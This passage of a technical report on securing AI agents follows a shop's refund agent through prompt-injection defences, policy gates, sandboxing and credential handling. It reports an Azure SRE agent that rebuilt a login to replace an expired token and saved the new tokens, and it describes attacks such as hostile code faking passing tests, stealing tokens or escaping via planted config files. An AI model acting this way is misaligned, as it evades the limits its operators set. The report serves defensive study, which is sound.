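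For the refund, the privileged model would write a short program that reads the ticket, has the quarantined model extract the order number, looks up the overcharge and issues the refund. Text in the ticket cannot add a step to this program, but it can still lead the quarantined model to extract the wrong order number. The interpreter tracks that the number came from a customer's text, so the shop can require the number to match an order in that customer's account before the program issues the refund.

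CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks on AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) addresses a gap in the design by extending it to several cooperating agents, where an injection stored in a database can travel from one agent to the next. It also finds the design much more secure than simpler defences, such as filtering the available tools or marking untrusted text, though with a modest loss of usefulness. Both papers' results come from one benchmark.

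The plan's language is another weak point. CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's features make plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a smaller language with bounded loops and simple conditions. CaMeL also needs to know what each tool does with its inputs, which is feasible for a refund tool but not for a shell command that starts an arbitrary script.

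### Facts the agent never receives

Sometimes an action breaks a rule because of a fact that is not in the conversation. Suppose the shop forbids refunds when the customer's bank is already reversing the charge. The ticket does not mention the reversal, and the agent has no other source for it. A gate that has only the conversation and the proposed call will permit the refund, even if it checks for that rule.

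*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such cases. In one, a user asks the agent to share a folder of introductory material with a new engineer. Human resources has temporarily put a document with pay guidance in that folder, under the harmless title "Team Reference Sheet". The user is entitled to make the request and nobody is attacking the system, but sharing the whole folder breaks company policy.

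Five models each handled 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones, and human reviewers judged all 600 runs. Each model committed violations in 54 to 59 of its 60 risky cases (90 to 98.3%). Wu and Gong then added the company's general rules to the prompt, but still withheld facts such as who may read which document. Violations fell from 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%) to 122 (40.7%). The improvement varied widely between models, with one still breaking the rules in 85% of risky cases and another in 25%. General rules in the prompt may make a model more cautious, but they don't identify which documents are restricted.

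The same runs then went through two kinds of check. The first searched the visible content for signs such as amounts of money and words about pay. It classified 68.8% of runs correctly and found 122 of 304 violations. The second used a database of people, documents and access rights to work out what the company's data would look like after each proposed action, then tested the result against seven rules. It classified 93.0% of runs correctly, found 267 violations and raised five false alarms.

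The setup of this comparison favours the check with the database, because Wu and Gong supplied it with every relevant fact and designed its rules around the same eight kinds of violation as the benchmark. Their prompt also urged the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, so a more cautious prompt might have produced fewer violations. When they removed entries from the database at random, the check found 86.8% of the violations on average with 90% of the entries left, and 51.6% with half left. For the shop, a rule about bank reversals therefore needs a check with current data on reversals, which will often be at the payments service.

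### What a monitor can enforce

All these checks watch an agent's actions and stop some of them. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies monitors of this kind can enforce. He treats a run of a system as a sequence of steps, and assumes that the monitor knows only the steps so far and intervenes before a forbidden one.

Write P(σ) for "run σ is acceptable". An enforceable policy then has to meet three conditions:

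1. It judges each run separately. A system satisfies the policy exactly when P(σ) holds for each of its runs.
2. A bad beginning cannot be put right. If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P is false for every continuation of τ.
3. A violation shows after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

The second condition exists because the run might end at any moment. The monitor therefore cannot let an unacceptable run continue, even if later steps would make it acceptable. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they state that some bad thing never happens.

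"No refund above 120 euros without approval" is a safety property, but "Every customer who was overcharged eventually gets a refund" is not, because the refund could still arrive however long the customer has waited. Adding a deadline turns the second rule into a safety property, but a gate still cannot enforce it by refusing actions, since the deadline will pass anyway. Schneider accordingly claims that every enforceable policy is a safety property, but does not claim the converse.

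Restrictions on information flow fail the first condition. An agent's reply reveals something about another customer if the reply would have been different had that customer's data been different. Checking this requires comparing runs, and the monitor observes only one. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after the agent has opened the other customer's file. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

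A rule about the past, on the other hand, causes no difficulty. Basin (2012) lists access rules that depend on history among the safety properties. The monitor only needs to remember enough, and a small state machine is sufficient to stop a third refund within an hour:

```
State:  T, the times of the refunds allowed so far (at first empty)

If the step is not a refund:
        allow it and leave T unchanged.
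If the step is a refund at time t, and fewer than two
times in T are later than t minus 60 minutes:
        allow it and add t to T.
```

The gate blocks any refund that no rule covers. Refunds at 10:00 and 10:20 go through. At 10:45, the gate blocks a third because the first two are both less than an hour old. At 11:05, only the 10:20 refund still counts, so the next one goes through.

The state needs as much protection as the rule. If the gate keeps T only in memory, a restart clears it and the agent gets two more refunds. If two requests arrive together, the gate must finish with one before it checks T for the other, because otherwise it may count only one earlier refund for each and allow both. Two refunds an hour also add up to 48 a day, or 5,760 euros at 120 euros each, so the shop may want a daily limit too.

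### Judging a history: Agent Control Protocol

A policy that judges each request separately cannot enforce the hourly limit. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, compared two gates on 500 requests for financial transfers, each acceptable by itself and given the same moderate risk score. The gate without memory approved all 500, while the one that used the same scoring and also kept a record of earlier requests let only two run without further review. It began referring requests for review after three actions and refusing them after eleven.

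The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result, because a gate without memory treats the 500th identical request exactly as it treats the first. The state machine above would also have stopped most of the repeated requests. The experiment doesn't show that the refused requests were bad. If a faulty product led to 500 justified refund requests in one day, the gate with memory would hold up 498 of them.

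Fernandez found problems in his own design. An earlier version counted all of an agent's requests together, so frequent harmless operations in one area raised the agent's risk score in another. The gate then refused valuable requests there that a gate without memory would have approved. The newer version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. This fixes the false refusals but multiplies the allowance, since each agent in a group gets two approved actions on the same resource and ten agents get twenty. If the shop wants to limit its total losses, it needs one count for all its agents, kept at a point that all their refunds pass through.

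An adversary who knew the whole scoring formula could also keep every request within the policy, so the gate never intervened. A separate monitor detected the fall in interventions before they stopped entirely. Checking the history adds little delay, as a typical decision took under a microsecond when the history was held in memory. Fernandez designed both the protocol and its tests, and his figures come from constructed workloads, not from a company's use of the protocol.

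### Judging observed effects: Tether

Even if a gate records every command string, those strings don't show which files the clean-up script deletes. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by first running each command on a disposable layer over the real files. The system records the command's calls to the operating system, and a proxy holds every outgoing network request. Tether translates the observed behaviour into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and compares these with a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

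Tether can let the script delete the shop's invoices in the disposable layer and then throw the layer away. It has no disposable copy of the payments service, so it must stop the refund request before the request leaves.

Tether also keeps track of where sensitive data has gone. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must not upload the company's inventory list.

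1. The agent uploads the report. The report is public, so Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but marks the report as sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the upload with exactly the same command. Tether refuses.

No check on the text of a single command can allow the first upload and refuse the second. The marking is deliberately cautious. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even when it did not. Schneider described this kind of stricter substitute for an information-flow policy.

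Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, one of system administration and one of software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). They also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed commands. It blocked 91.6% of the attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, it blocked 89.2% of the attacks and 3.5% of the harmless runs. Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behaviour is not apparent from the command line.

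Tether's main test counted a run as in scope only if every action happened in the foreground, where the system could trace it, and had effects that Tether can model. This left out work with databases and background processes, which Tether can currently only block. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require someone or something to understand the content, as when an agent puts a malicious change into a file it is allowed to edit. The same is true of a faulty billing fix.

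The policy had also been adjusted several times against benchmark runs, which makes the comparison with Auto Mode less even and may make both of Tether's figures better than they would be on new tasks. An adaptive test gives some reassurance. A model instructed to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers had fixed the faults it exposed. That test had ten tasks in a simple artificial environment.

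Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would stop that run and about 47 harmless ones. In 50 of the 74 false alarms, though, the agent had edited a protected file that its task did not mention, which an employee might well want to know about. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files without necessarily using their content.

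### Eight designs compared

Jing tested eight designs on the same benchmark, from direct execution to a policy gate inside an operating-system sandbox. The main results cover 117 disguised dangerous commands that could have run and 54 ordinary tasks.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that checks command strings | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
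| Full policy layer | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, with a second check of file contents before execution | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

Several things changed together between the string gate and the full policy layer, including the kinds of request accepted and the behaviour after a failure, so the improvements in those rows cannot be credited solely to the components named there. Only the last two steps each isolate a single cause. The second check of file contents changed none of the 117 outcomes, since it guards against a file changing after approval. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the policy layer had let through.

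The 7.7% is a prediction from a model of the sandbox's behaviour; Jing did not run every case in the sandbox itself. When he ran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is largely a coincidence, because the model had also predicted five successes, but none of them were among the five that occurred. Three of the real successes deleted files inside the agent's own workspace. This suggests a limit of the sandbox, which cannot distinguish the files there that still matter to the shop.

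Running the same commands with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence for it. In 45 of 88 usable pairs, the command failed with the sandbox on and ran with it off, and the reverse never happened. The sandbox therefore made a large difference on this one Windows machine, though the exact rate of remaining attacks is uncertain.

The policy gate refused no ordinary tasks. All six false refusals came from the sandbox, which blocked writes to folders that the gate allowed. A company can avoid many such refusals by giving both the same list of permitted folders. With only 54 tasks, the true rate of false refusals could be anywhere from about 5 to 22%.

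### Which check belongs where

The shop's own gate, which matches each refund to the order in the ticket, belongs in a tool proxy that accepts only typed requests. The hourly limit can go there too if all the shop's agents use the same proxy. Otherwise it belongs at the payments service, along with the cap on the amount and any rules that depend on facts only the service has, such as an earlier refund by an employee.

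File deletions and other shell commands need to be checked by what they do, so the sandbox should decide which files a script can touch. Where sensitive data might leave in several steps, a system like Tether can also record where the data went. The network exit should block every route from the execution environment to the payments service so that a script can't bypass the proxy. A runtime hook is useful mainly for catching honest mistakes early and asking the user what they meant.

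Schneider showed that monitors in series together enforce the conjunction of their separate policies, so an action goes through only if all of them allow it. An extra check therefore improves security only when it blocks something bad that the others would have let through. The sandbox did this in Jing's comparison because it checked what a command did to files, whereas the gate mostly checked how the command was written. A second filter on command strings would probably have let many of the same 36 attacks through.

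False refusals accumulate in the same way. If five checks each independently refuse 5% of ordinary requests by mistake, together they refuse about 23%. Checks that use different methods can still fail together, for instance when one administrator's account can switch them all off, or when two of them rely on the same wrong order number from the runtime.

Judging security by the number of layers can be misleading. A refund of 120 euros to the wrong customer passes the sandbox, the network exit and the provider's cap because none of them has access to the ticket. A fourth check without that access would also let the refund through.

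## How should the runtime be separated from the environment where its code runs?

The model may have read a hostile ticket before it wrote the billing fix, so the shop has to assume that the code its tests run may be hostile too. The harm that code can do depends largely on where the runtime runs.

### Three layouts

Many hosted platforms put the runtime and the generated code in one container or virtual machine. *Tide* (2026), which proposes a way to save memory on such platforms, describes cloud agents whose harness, workspace and tool processes share a small virtual machine, while the model runs elsewhere. The virtual machine protects other customers on the same server, but it does not protect the runtime from code running inside the same machine. A hostile test, for example, can read the conversation, copy any stored token, change the runtime's settings and report to the model that every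 test passed.

The runtime can instead stay outside the container and call it as a tool. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, keeps its controller on the host and runs a small server inside the container, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). The controller sends actions to that server over HTTP. Hostile code in the container can then reach the workspace, the server and whatever the network rules permit. It also controls the reply that the runtime has to parse. A flaw in the parser could let an attacker into the runtime, and the reply's text may contain a prompt injection.

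On a developer's own computer, the runtime usually runs under the user's account and confines only the commands it starts. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build rely on the operating system or a language runtime for isolation, not on a virtual machine. Hostile code therefore shares a kernel with the user's browser and keys, and only the sandbox's rules keep it away from them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that many products sandbox only shell commands. Hooks, local tool servers and the scripts in "skills" (packaged instructions for an agent) often run outside the sandbox.

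| Layout | What hostile code reaches directly | What it reaches only through a further flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime and code in one container | The workspace, the runtime, the conversation and any credentials stored there | The host and its other containers |
| Runtime outside the container | The workspace, the permitted network and the text that returns to the model | The runtime, its credentials and the host |
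| Runtime on the user's computer, commands confined | The workspace, and any other files and addresses the sandbox permits | The runtime and the rest of the user's files |

Many people use none of these protections. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own network, a startup community and university forums, and treats the result as anecdotal.

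### How Anthropic split its hosted agents

Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which the company described in April 2026, used to run in a single container but moved its runtime outside it. The single container had caused problems even before security was considered. When a session got stuck, Anthropic's engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a harness bug, a lost packet and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held customer data, so the company in effect could not debug it. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their own private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

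The shared container also made tokens easy to steal. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower tokens would have limited the damage, but relying on them would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. Anthropic instead put the tokens where generated code cannot reach them.

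Five calls now connect the harness, the sandbox and the session log.

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool or command and returns a string |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new container from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Retrieves the session's log |

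To test the billing fix, the harness would call `execute` with the test command and receive the test output as text. The harness does not depend on what kind of machine runs the tests, so it can use several sandboxes, including some in a customer's own network. Code running in a customer's network may be able to reach internal services there, so the customer has to restrict the code's connections.

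If the container crashes during the tests, `execute` returns an error, which the harness passes to Claude as a failed tool call. Claude can try again, and `provision` supplies a new container. Edits that existed only on the old container's disk are presumably lost. If the harness crashes, `wake` starts another, which calls `getSession` and continues from the last event. Both recoveries depend on the session log, which has to survive when the other parts fail.

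If the harness crashes after an action but before the `emitEvent` call, its replacement may repeat the action, which is harmless for a test run but not for a refund.

Anthropic reports that the split also reduced time to first token, the delay between accepting work and producing the first piece of the answer. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. In the old design, every session had to start a container, clone the repository and fetch pending events before the model could begin, even if the session never ran a command. The new harness starts immediately and requests a container only if the session needs one.

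These are the company's own figures. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) repeats them as results of its testing, but neither article gives the actual delays, the number of sessions or the mix of tasks. The figures also cover only the start of a job, so a session that runs tests may still wait for its container later. The old design made every session wait for container set-up, so a platform that kept the runtime and the code together but prepared containers in advance might have closed much of the gap.

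Most of Anthropic's reasons for the split would apply even if nobody attacked the service. The split improves security only to a limited extent. Hostile test code in the sandbox cannot reach the tokens for other tools, but it can still push to the repository because Anthropic configures Git access when it creates the container.

### Four ways to isolate the environment

Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles a program's system calls (its requests to the kernel) and how much of the host's kernel is exposed to hostile code.

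A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, network and other processes, but the host's kernel still handles all their system calls. *Aquifer* (2026) points out that one flaw in that kernel can therefore compromise everyone on the server.

System-call filters also rely on the host's kernel, but restrict which operations a process can request. On Linux, Landlock limits a process to certain files and network ports, while seccomp blocks whole kinds of system call. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) combine the two in a sandbox that needs neither administrator rights nor a container image. A supervisor outside the sandbox makes decisions that depend on run-time details, such as which web address a program is requesting. The sandbox still shares the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng do not claim to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws. They recommend a small virtual machine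 when hostile tenants share a server.

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that answers system calls in place of the host's kernel. In Google's gVisor, this program is the Sentry, and a second program, the Gofer, forwards file requests to the host. An attacker has to defeat the Sentry before attacking the host's kernel through the smaller set of calls that the Sentry makes. Some programs that run in ordinary containers fail in gVisor because it doesn't implement every system call, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

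A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the code its own kernel and uses the processor's virtualisation features to isolate it from the host. A monitor program on the host, such as Firecracker, emulates a few devices for the microVM. Hostile code that takes over the inner kernel still has to break the monitor to reach the host. The microVM and the host share the physical processor and memory, and the monitor runs on the host's kernel.

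In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products in their default settings on one Linux server. They ran a short Python data program 100 times in each and recorded which kinds of system call reached the host. The Firecracker product used 13 kinds, gVisor 41 and the container product 62. Firecracker's own filter would have permitted at most 55 kinds and gVisor's at most 84. They found no such filter on the container product.

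The counts indicate how wide each interface to the host is, not how many exploitable flaws it has, and a rarely used call can be the dangerous one. Products of the same type also differed. Another microVM product, microsandbox, used 25 kinds of call and had no filter on its monitor, so a buyer can't fully assess a product just from knowing that it is a microVM.

### What the isolation costs

Wang and Zheng give rough sandbox startup times of 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker containers without administrator rights. In their own experiments, they timed only Sandlock and an ordinary Docker installation, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command.

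Before code can run in a new sandbox, the machine must start and the code's packages must load. A platform can save a snapshot of a machine's memory after the packages have loaded and restore it for each new sandbox. In tests by *Readie* (2026), restored sandboxes were ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Saving a snapshot during a task takes longer than restoring one. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured about 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 to restore with the microVM platform E2B, and 0.84 and 0.64 seconds with CubeSandbox, another microVM platform.

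How much a running sandbox slows code depends on what the code does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports that gVisor does not slow ordinary memory access but does slow system calls and file access. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40%. *Nanvix* (2026) measured the round-trip time of a small web request to a program and found a median of 121 microseconds for a plain process, 240 with Firecracker and 387 with gVisor.

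Sandboxing slows a server far more when sandboxes restart often. When every request in the Nanvix tests started a new sandbox, one server could sustain 4,310 requests a second with plain processes, but only 43 with Firecracker and fewer than 9 with gVisor. Nanvix's developers describe this set-up as slightly pathological, and an agent that keeps one sandbox for a whole task avoids most of the slowdown.

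NVIDIA argues that virtualisation usually adds little time compared with calls to the model. The healthcare deployment supports this, since its model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. The argument is weaker for coding agents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that operating-system work, such as running tools and setting up the environment, took 55 to 60% of the time in coding tasks, though it studied one agent framework and one benchmark. Isolation slows only some of that work, but slower file reads may well cause a noticeable delay for a billing agent that runs a large test suite.

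The number of sandboxes matters more than the small delay in starting each one. If an agent runs 30 commands a minute, starting a new container for each command at 300 milliseconds adds nine seconds, while starting a new process sandbox at 6 milliseconds adds about 0.2 seconds. Shutting a sandbox down between commands can also cost more than leaving it idle. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) estimated that, at a commercial microVM service's prices, saving and stopping the sandbox after every tool call would cut processor and memory charges by 65%, but snapshot charges would raise the total to 4.9 times the original.

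One sandbox per session is a reasonable compromise. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends this for agents on Kubernetes. Its design takes each sandbox from a pool started in advance and discards it after the session, because a reused sandbox can carry data or planted files from one user to the next.

### Programs outside that trust the output

Suppose a developer at the shop runs the agent on a laptop, in a project folder that the sandbox shares with the code editor. Hostile test code writes an editor settings file into the folder, which the sandbox permits because the agent's job is to change files there. When the developer next opens the folder, the editor loads the settings and runs a command from them with the developer's permissions. The hostile code has gained control outside the sandbox without attacking the kernel, and a microVM that shares the same folder would not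 have stopped it.

Many programs act on files in this way. Shells run start-up files, Git runs hooks, build systems run scripts, and test services run workflow files after a push. Agents load instructions and tool settings from the folders they work in. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* notes that an agent with no command tool can still cause code to run if it can write a file that another process later executes. A malicious hook setting in a shared repository can reach everyone who clones it. The Pillar Security case studies that Karliner described in SC Media involved popular coding tools and editors.

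The boundary therefore has to include every outside program that executes the environment's output, loads it as configuration or otherwise acts on it. For the billing agent, these programs are the runtime that parses the test results, the build service that compiles the fix and the code editors that employees use to review it. The company can keep some files out of the agent's reach, inspect others before they leave the environment, and also sandbox the programs that read the rest.

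*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) inspects files as they leave the agent's microVM. The agent works there on a copy of the project that omits Git's internal folder and files that hold credentials. Its changes come back as a patch, a list of differences. The host checks that it parses the patch the same way Git does, then has a separate service decide on every file before writing any of them. Sensitive files also need a person's explicit consent.

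The checking code can itself be attacked through the input it reads. Ghosh tested the host's parsers and filters with malformed input and fixed the nine faults he found. The software is an early version and runs Firecracker without the extra confinement Firecracker offers for its monitor. The software also doesn't establish that an approved file is correct or harmless, so someone still has to read the billing fix.

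### NVIDIA's recommended controls

NVIDIA's internal team of attackers divides its advice on coding agents into three controls that it considers mandatory and six that it recommends.

| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| Mandatory: allow network connections only to known-good places | Hostile code could otherwise send data out or open a remote shell |
| Mandatory: block writes outside the workspace | Some files there run automatically, so a planted command could escape the sandbox or survive the session |
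| Mandatory: block the agent from changing its configuration files anywhere | Hooks and tool settings often start programs outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Secrets and details of the machine help an attacker |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | File tools, hooks and local tool servers otherwise offer a way around the sandbox |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Agents run arbitrary code, which can attack a shared kernel |
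| Ask the user again for every exception | One legitimate approval could otherwise permit a later attack |
| Supply only the secrets that the task needs | An attacker who controls the agent can then use only those |
| Destroy and recreate sandboxes regularly | Old code, credentials and private data build up in them |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because a runtime hook can't control what a command does once it starts. It also wants some limits to hold even if the user approves an exception. A user who approves requests all day may stop reading them, so a user's approval should not be enough to let an agent change its own configuration.

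The follow-up guide draws on six months of assessments, mostly of agents connected to chat. It ranks control over who can access the agent first, then sandboxing, then network limits. Access comes first because the team often found agents that held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. Good network limits forced the attackers to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable, though they could still sometimes get it to reveal secrets in the chat. NVIDIA gives no counts of agents or successful attacks, so its ranking is expert judgement.

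The advice to sandbox everything and Anthropic's decision to move the harness out of the container address different problems. On a laptop, the harness needs confinement because it starts hooks and plugins next to the user's own files. When the harness runs in a hosted service, it needs protection from the code it sends to the container. A company can both confine and protect the harness by putting an outer boundary around the whole agent and an inner one between the harness and the generated code. NVIDIA's reference design is close to this, with a virtual machine for each user and a further sandbox inside it.

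### The case for keeping them together

A single container is easier to build and use. In Anthropic's old design, the harness could edit files with direct system calls, and engineers did not have to design interfaces between services. A runtime outside the container has to send each edit and command over a connection and handle connection failures. With several environments, the model also has to decide where to send its work, which Anthropic says earlier models could not do well.

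For local use, convenience affects whether people accept any protection at all. Respondents to Prasakis's survey complained about having to set up their tools, settings and logins again inside a sandbox, and about sharing files with it. A developer who gives up on a virtual machine and runs the agent without restrictions is less protected than one who keeps using a simple system-call filter.

The case for running the runtime and its code in the same container is strongest when the gate, the executor, the payments token and the ledger are all outside it. Hostile code that captures the runtime can then propose any refund, but the gate already treats proposals as possibly hostile. The code can still read the customer's ticket, falsify the events that the runtime reports, and use the runtime's model access at the shop's expense, unless a proxy outside the container limits that use.

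Projects with weaker isolation often have weaker checks too. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found a policy engine in every project it examined that used container isolation, but in only 23% of the others. Agents without isolation more often relied on asking the user or filtering commands. Isolation and checks can't replace each other. As *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, a perfectly isolated process can still delete something it shouldn't within its workspace, and an approval rule can't contain a process that has escaped.

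An agent that reformats code in a disposable copy can reasonably share a container with its runtime if it has no credentials and a human reads every change. The billing agent reads strangers' tickets and can request money transfers, so the shop should run its tests in a container that the runtime calls from outside, and should treat anything the container returns as untrusted.

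## Who should hold credentials and approvals?

The container that runs the shop's tests doesn't need the payments token, but the payments service won't issue a refund unless some part of the system presents it. When a manager approves a larger refund, something also has to carry the approval to the executor. Letting the agent hold both the token and the approval is convenient but risky.

### A reusable token is authority

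Many services accept bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a formal model of how authority passes between programs, sums this up as "possession implies usability". In the model, a token carries a set of privileges, each allowing a particular act on a particular object, and whoever holds the token can use all of them.

Suppose the shop's token can refund any of 40,000 orders, and the agent's task concerns one of them. The shop's policy may forbid refunds on the other 39,999, but the payments service doesn't check that policy. Code that copies the token from a file can call the service directly, even from a computer outside the shop, and the gate will have no record of the call. Anyone with a copy of the token therefore has the full Priv(t), because the shop's policy applies only to requests that pass through its gate.

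### Short-lived and narrow tokens

A company can limit what a token permits and how long it lasts. In the scheme OpenAI describes, the company creates a task token when someone starts a task. The token is tied to the runtime and the person who started the task, and it can state the task's purpose and scope. The runtime exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. The company can therefore refuse a request before any usable credential exists.

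A short token lifetime does little by itself, because software works quickly. Azure's managed identity tokens last about an hour, according to Microsoft's documentation. An attacker with a payments token that lasts an hour could issue 3,600 refunds at one a second, worth 432,000 euros at 120 euros each. A token limited to a single order would prevent this, but not every service offers one. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) notes in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that restricted keys for the payments company Stripe limit the scope of access but do not authorise individual transactions.

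An agent can also respond to an expired credential by looking for another one. Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe a case in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). Their Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. During an early test, its harness gave it a short-lived GitHub token, which expired. Although nobody had attacked it, the agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to disk for reuse.

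### Using a secret without holding it

Anthropic's Managed Agents service has two ways of keeping credentials away from the agent. One, used for Git, is to attach the credential to a resource. The service uses a repository's access token to copy the code into a new sandbox, then builds the token into the copy's connection to the original, so the agent can push and pull without handling the token. Anthropic does not explain where the token is stored. If it is in Git's ordinary settings file, any program in the sandbox that can open that file can read the token. Limiting the token to one repository would confine the damage to that repository.

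For other tools, Anthropic keeps the credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude calls these tools through a proxy, which receives a token associated with the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness ever has the credential.

Microsoft adopted a similar rule for Azure SRE Agent: "The sandbox can use credentials, but it can't possess them." Programs such as Git still request credentials in the usual way, but receive an opaque handle, a string that works only at the proxy. When the program's outgoing request leaves the sandbox, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so a handle for one repository does not work for another in the same organisation.

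Restricting the sandbox's network connections would not have been enough, because the agent needs access to GitHub, and that is often where a thief would use a stolen GitHub token.

Microsoft's product documentation describes a separate identity service that issues a short-lived token to the process running a tool. Elsewhere it describes a proxy that attaches tokens so that tool code never handles them. If the process does receive a real token, hostile code there may be able to copy it, which leaves some doubt about the documentation's claim that credential theft is "structurally impossible".

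| Arrangement | What hostile code in the sandbox could steal | What it could do without stealing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable token in the sandbox | A token that works until it expires or someone revokes it | Anything the token permits |
| Short-lived, narrow token in the sandbox | A token for a few acts over a short time | Those few acts |
| Credential attached to a repository | Possibly that repository's token | Push to the repository |
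| Vault and proxy | No outside credential | Influence the calls the proxy makes for the session |
| Single-use handle | A handle that works only at the proxy | Influence the content of one request |

A proxy cannot protect secrets that arrive as ordinary data. During one investigation, Azure SRE Agent found a credential in a customer's repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it. The secret was then in places that nobody would think to check when replacing it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool results before the model receives them. The proxy and its vault also become valuable targets because they bring many credentials together.

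### The confused deputy

An agent can misuse a credential without stealing it, by getting the credential's holder to act on a bad request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write to files there so that it could record statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

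The user had no right to change the billing file. The compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped much either, since other files in SYSX were also sensitive.

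*Proof-of-Continuity* defines a confused deputy in terms of a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), the right to perform act r on object o. U lacks the privilege, D has it, U sends D a request, and D performs r on o as a consequence. The credential proxy in the refund example can meet all these conditions:

1. A customer writes in her ticket that the overcharge was on order 6120, which belongs to a friend. The real overcharge was on her own order, 5083.
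2. The model believes her and proposes a refund of 120 euros on order 6120.
3. The runtime sends the proposal to the proxy with a valid session token.
4. The proxy recognises the session and adds the payments credential.
5. The payments service accepts the credential, which covers every order, and pays.

The credential never left the vault, but the customer still got the proxy to use it for an order she had no right to refund.

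Checking the permissions of the employee who started the agent may not prevent this. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a user asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent can open the personnel database but the user can't, so the agent should refuse. In the shop, though, the employee may be allowed to refund any order, so the proxy also has to compare the request with the task.

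Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of common software for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them limit which tools an agent can call, but none, by default, checks a call's amount or destination against a policy and refuses calls that fail. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain's normal path carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add their own checks, so the audit is evidence about defaults and not about every product built with this software.

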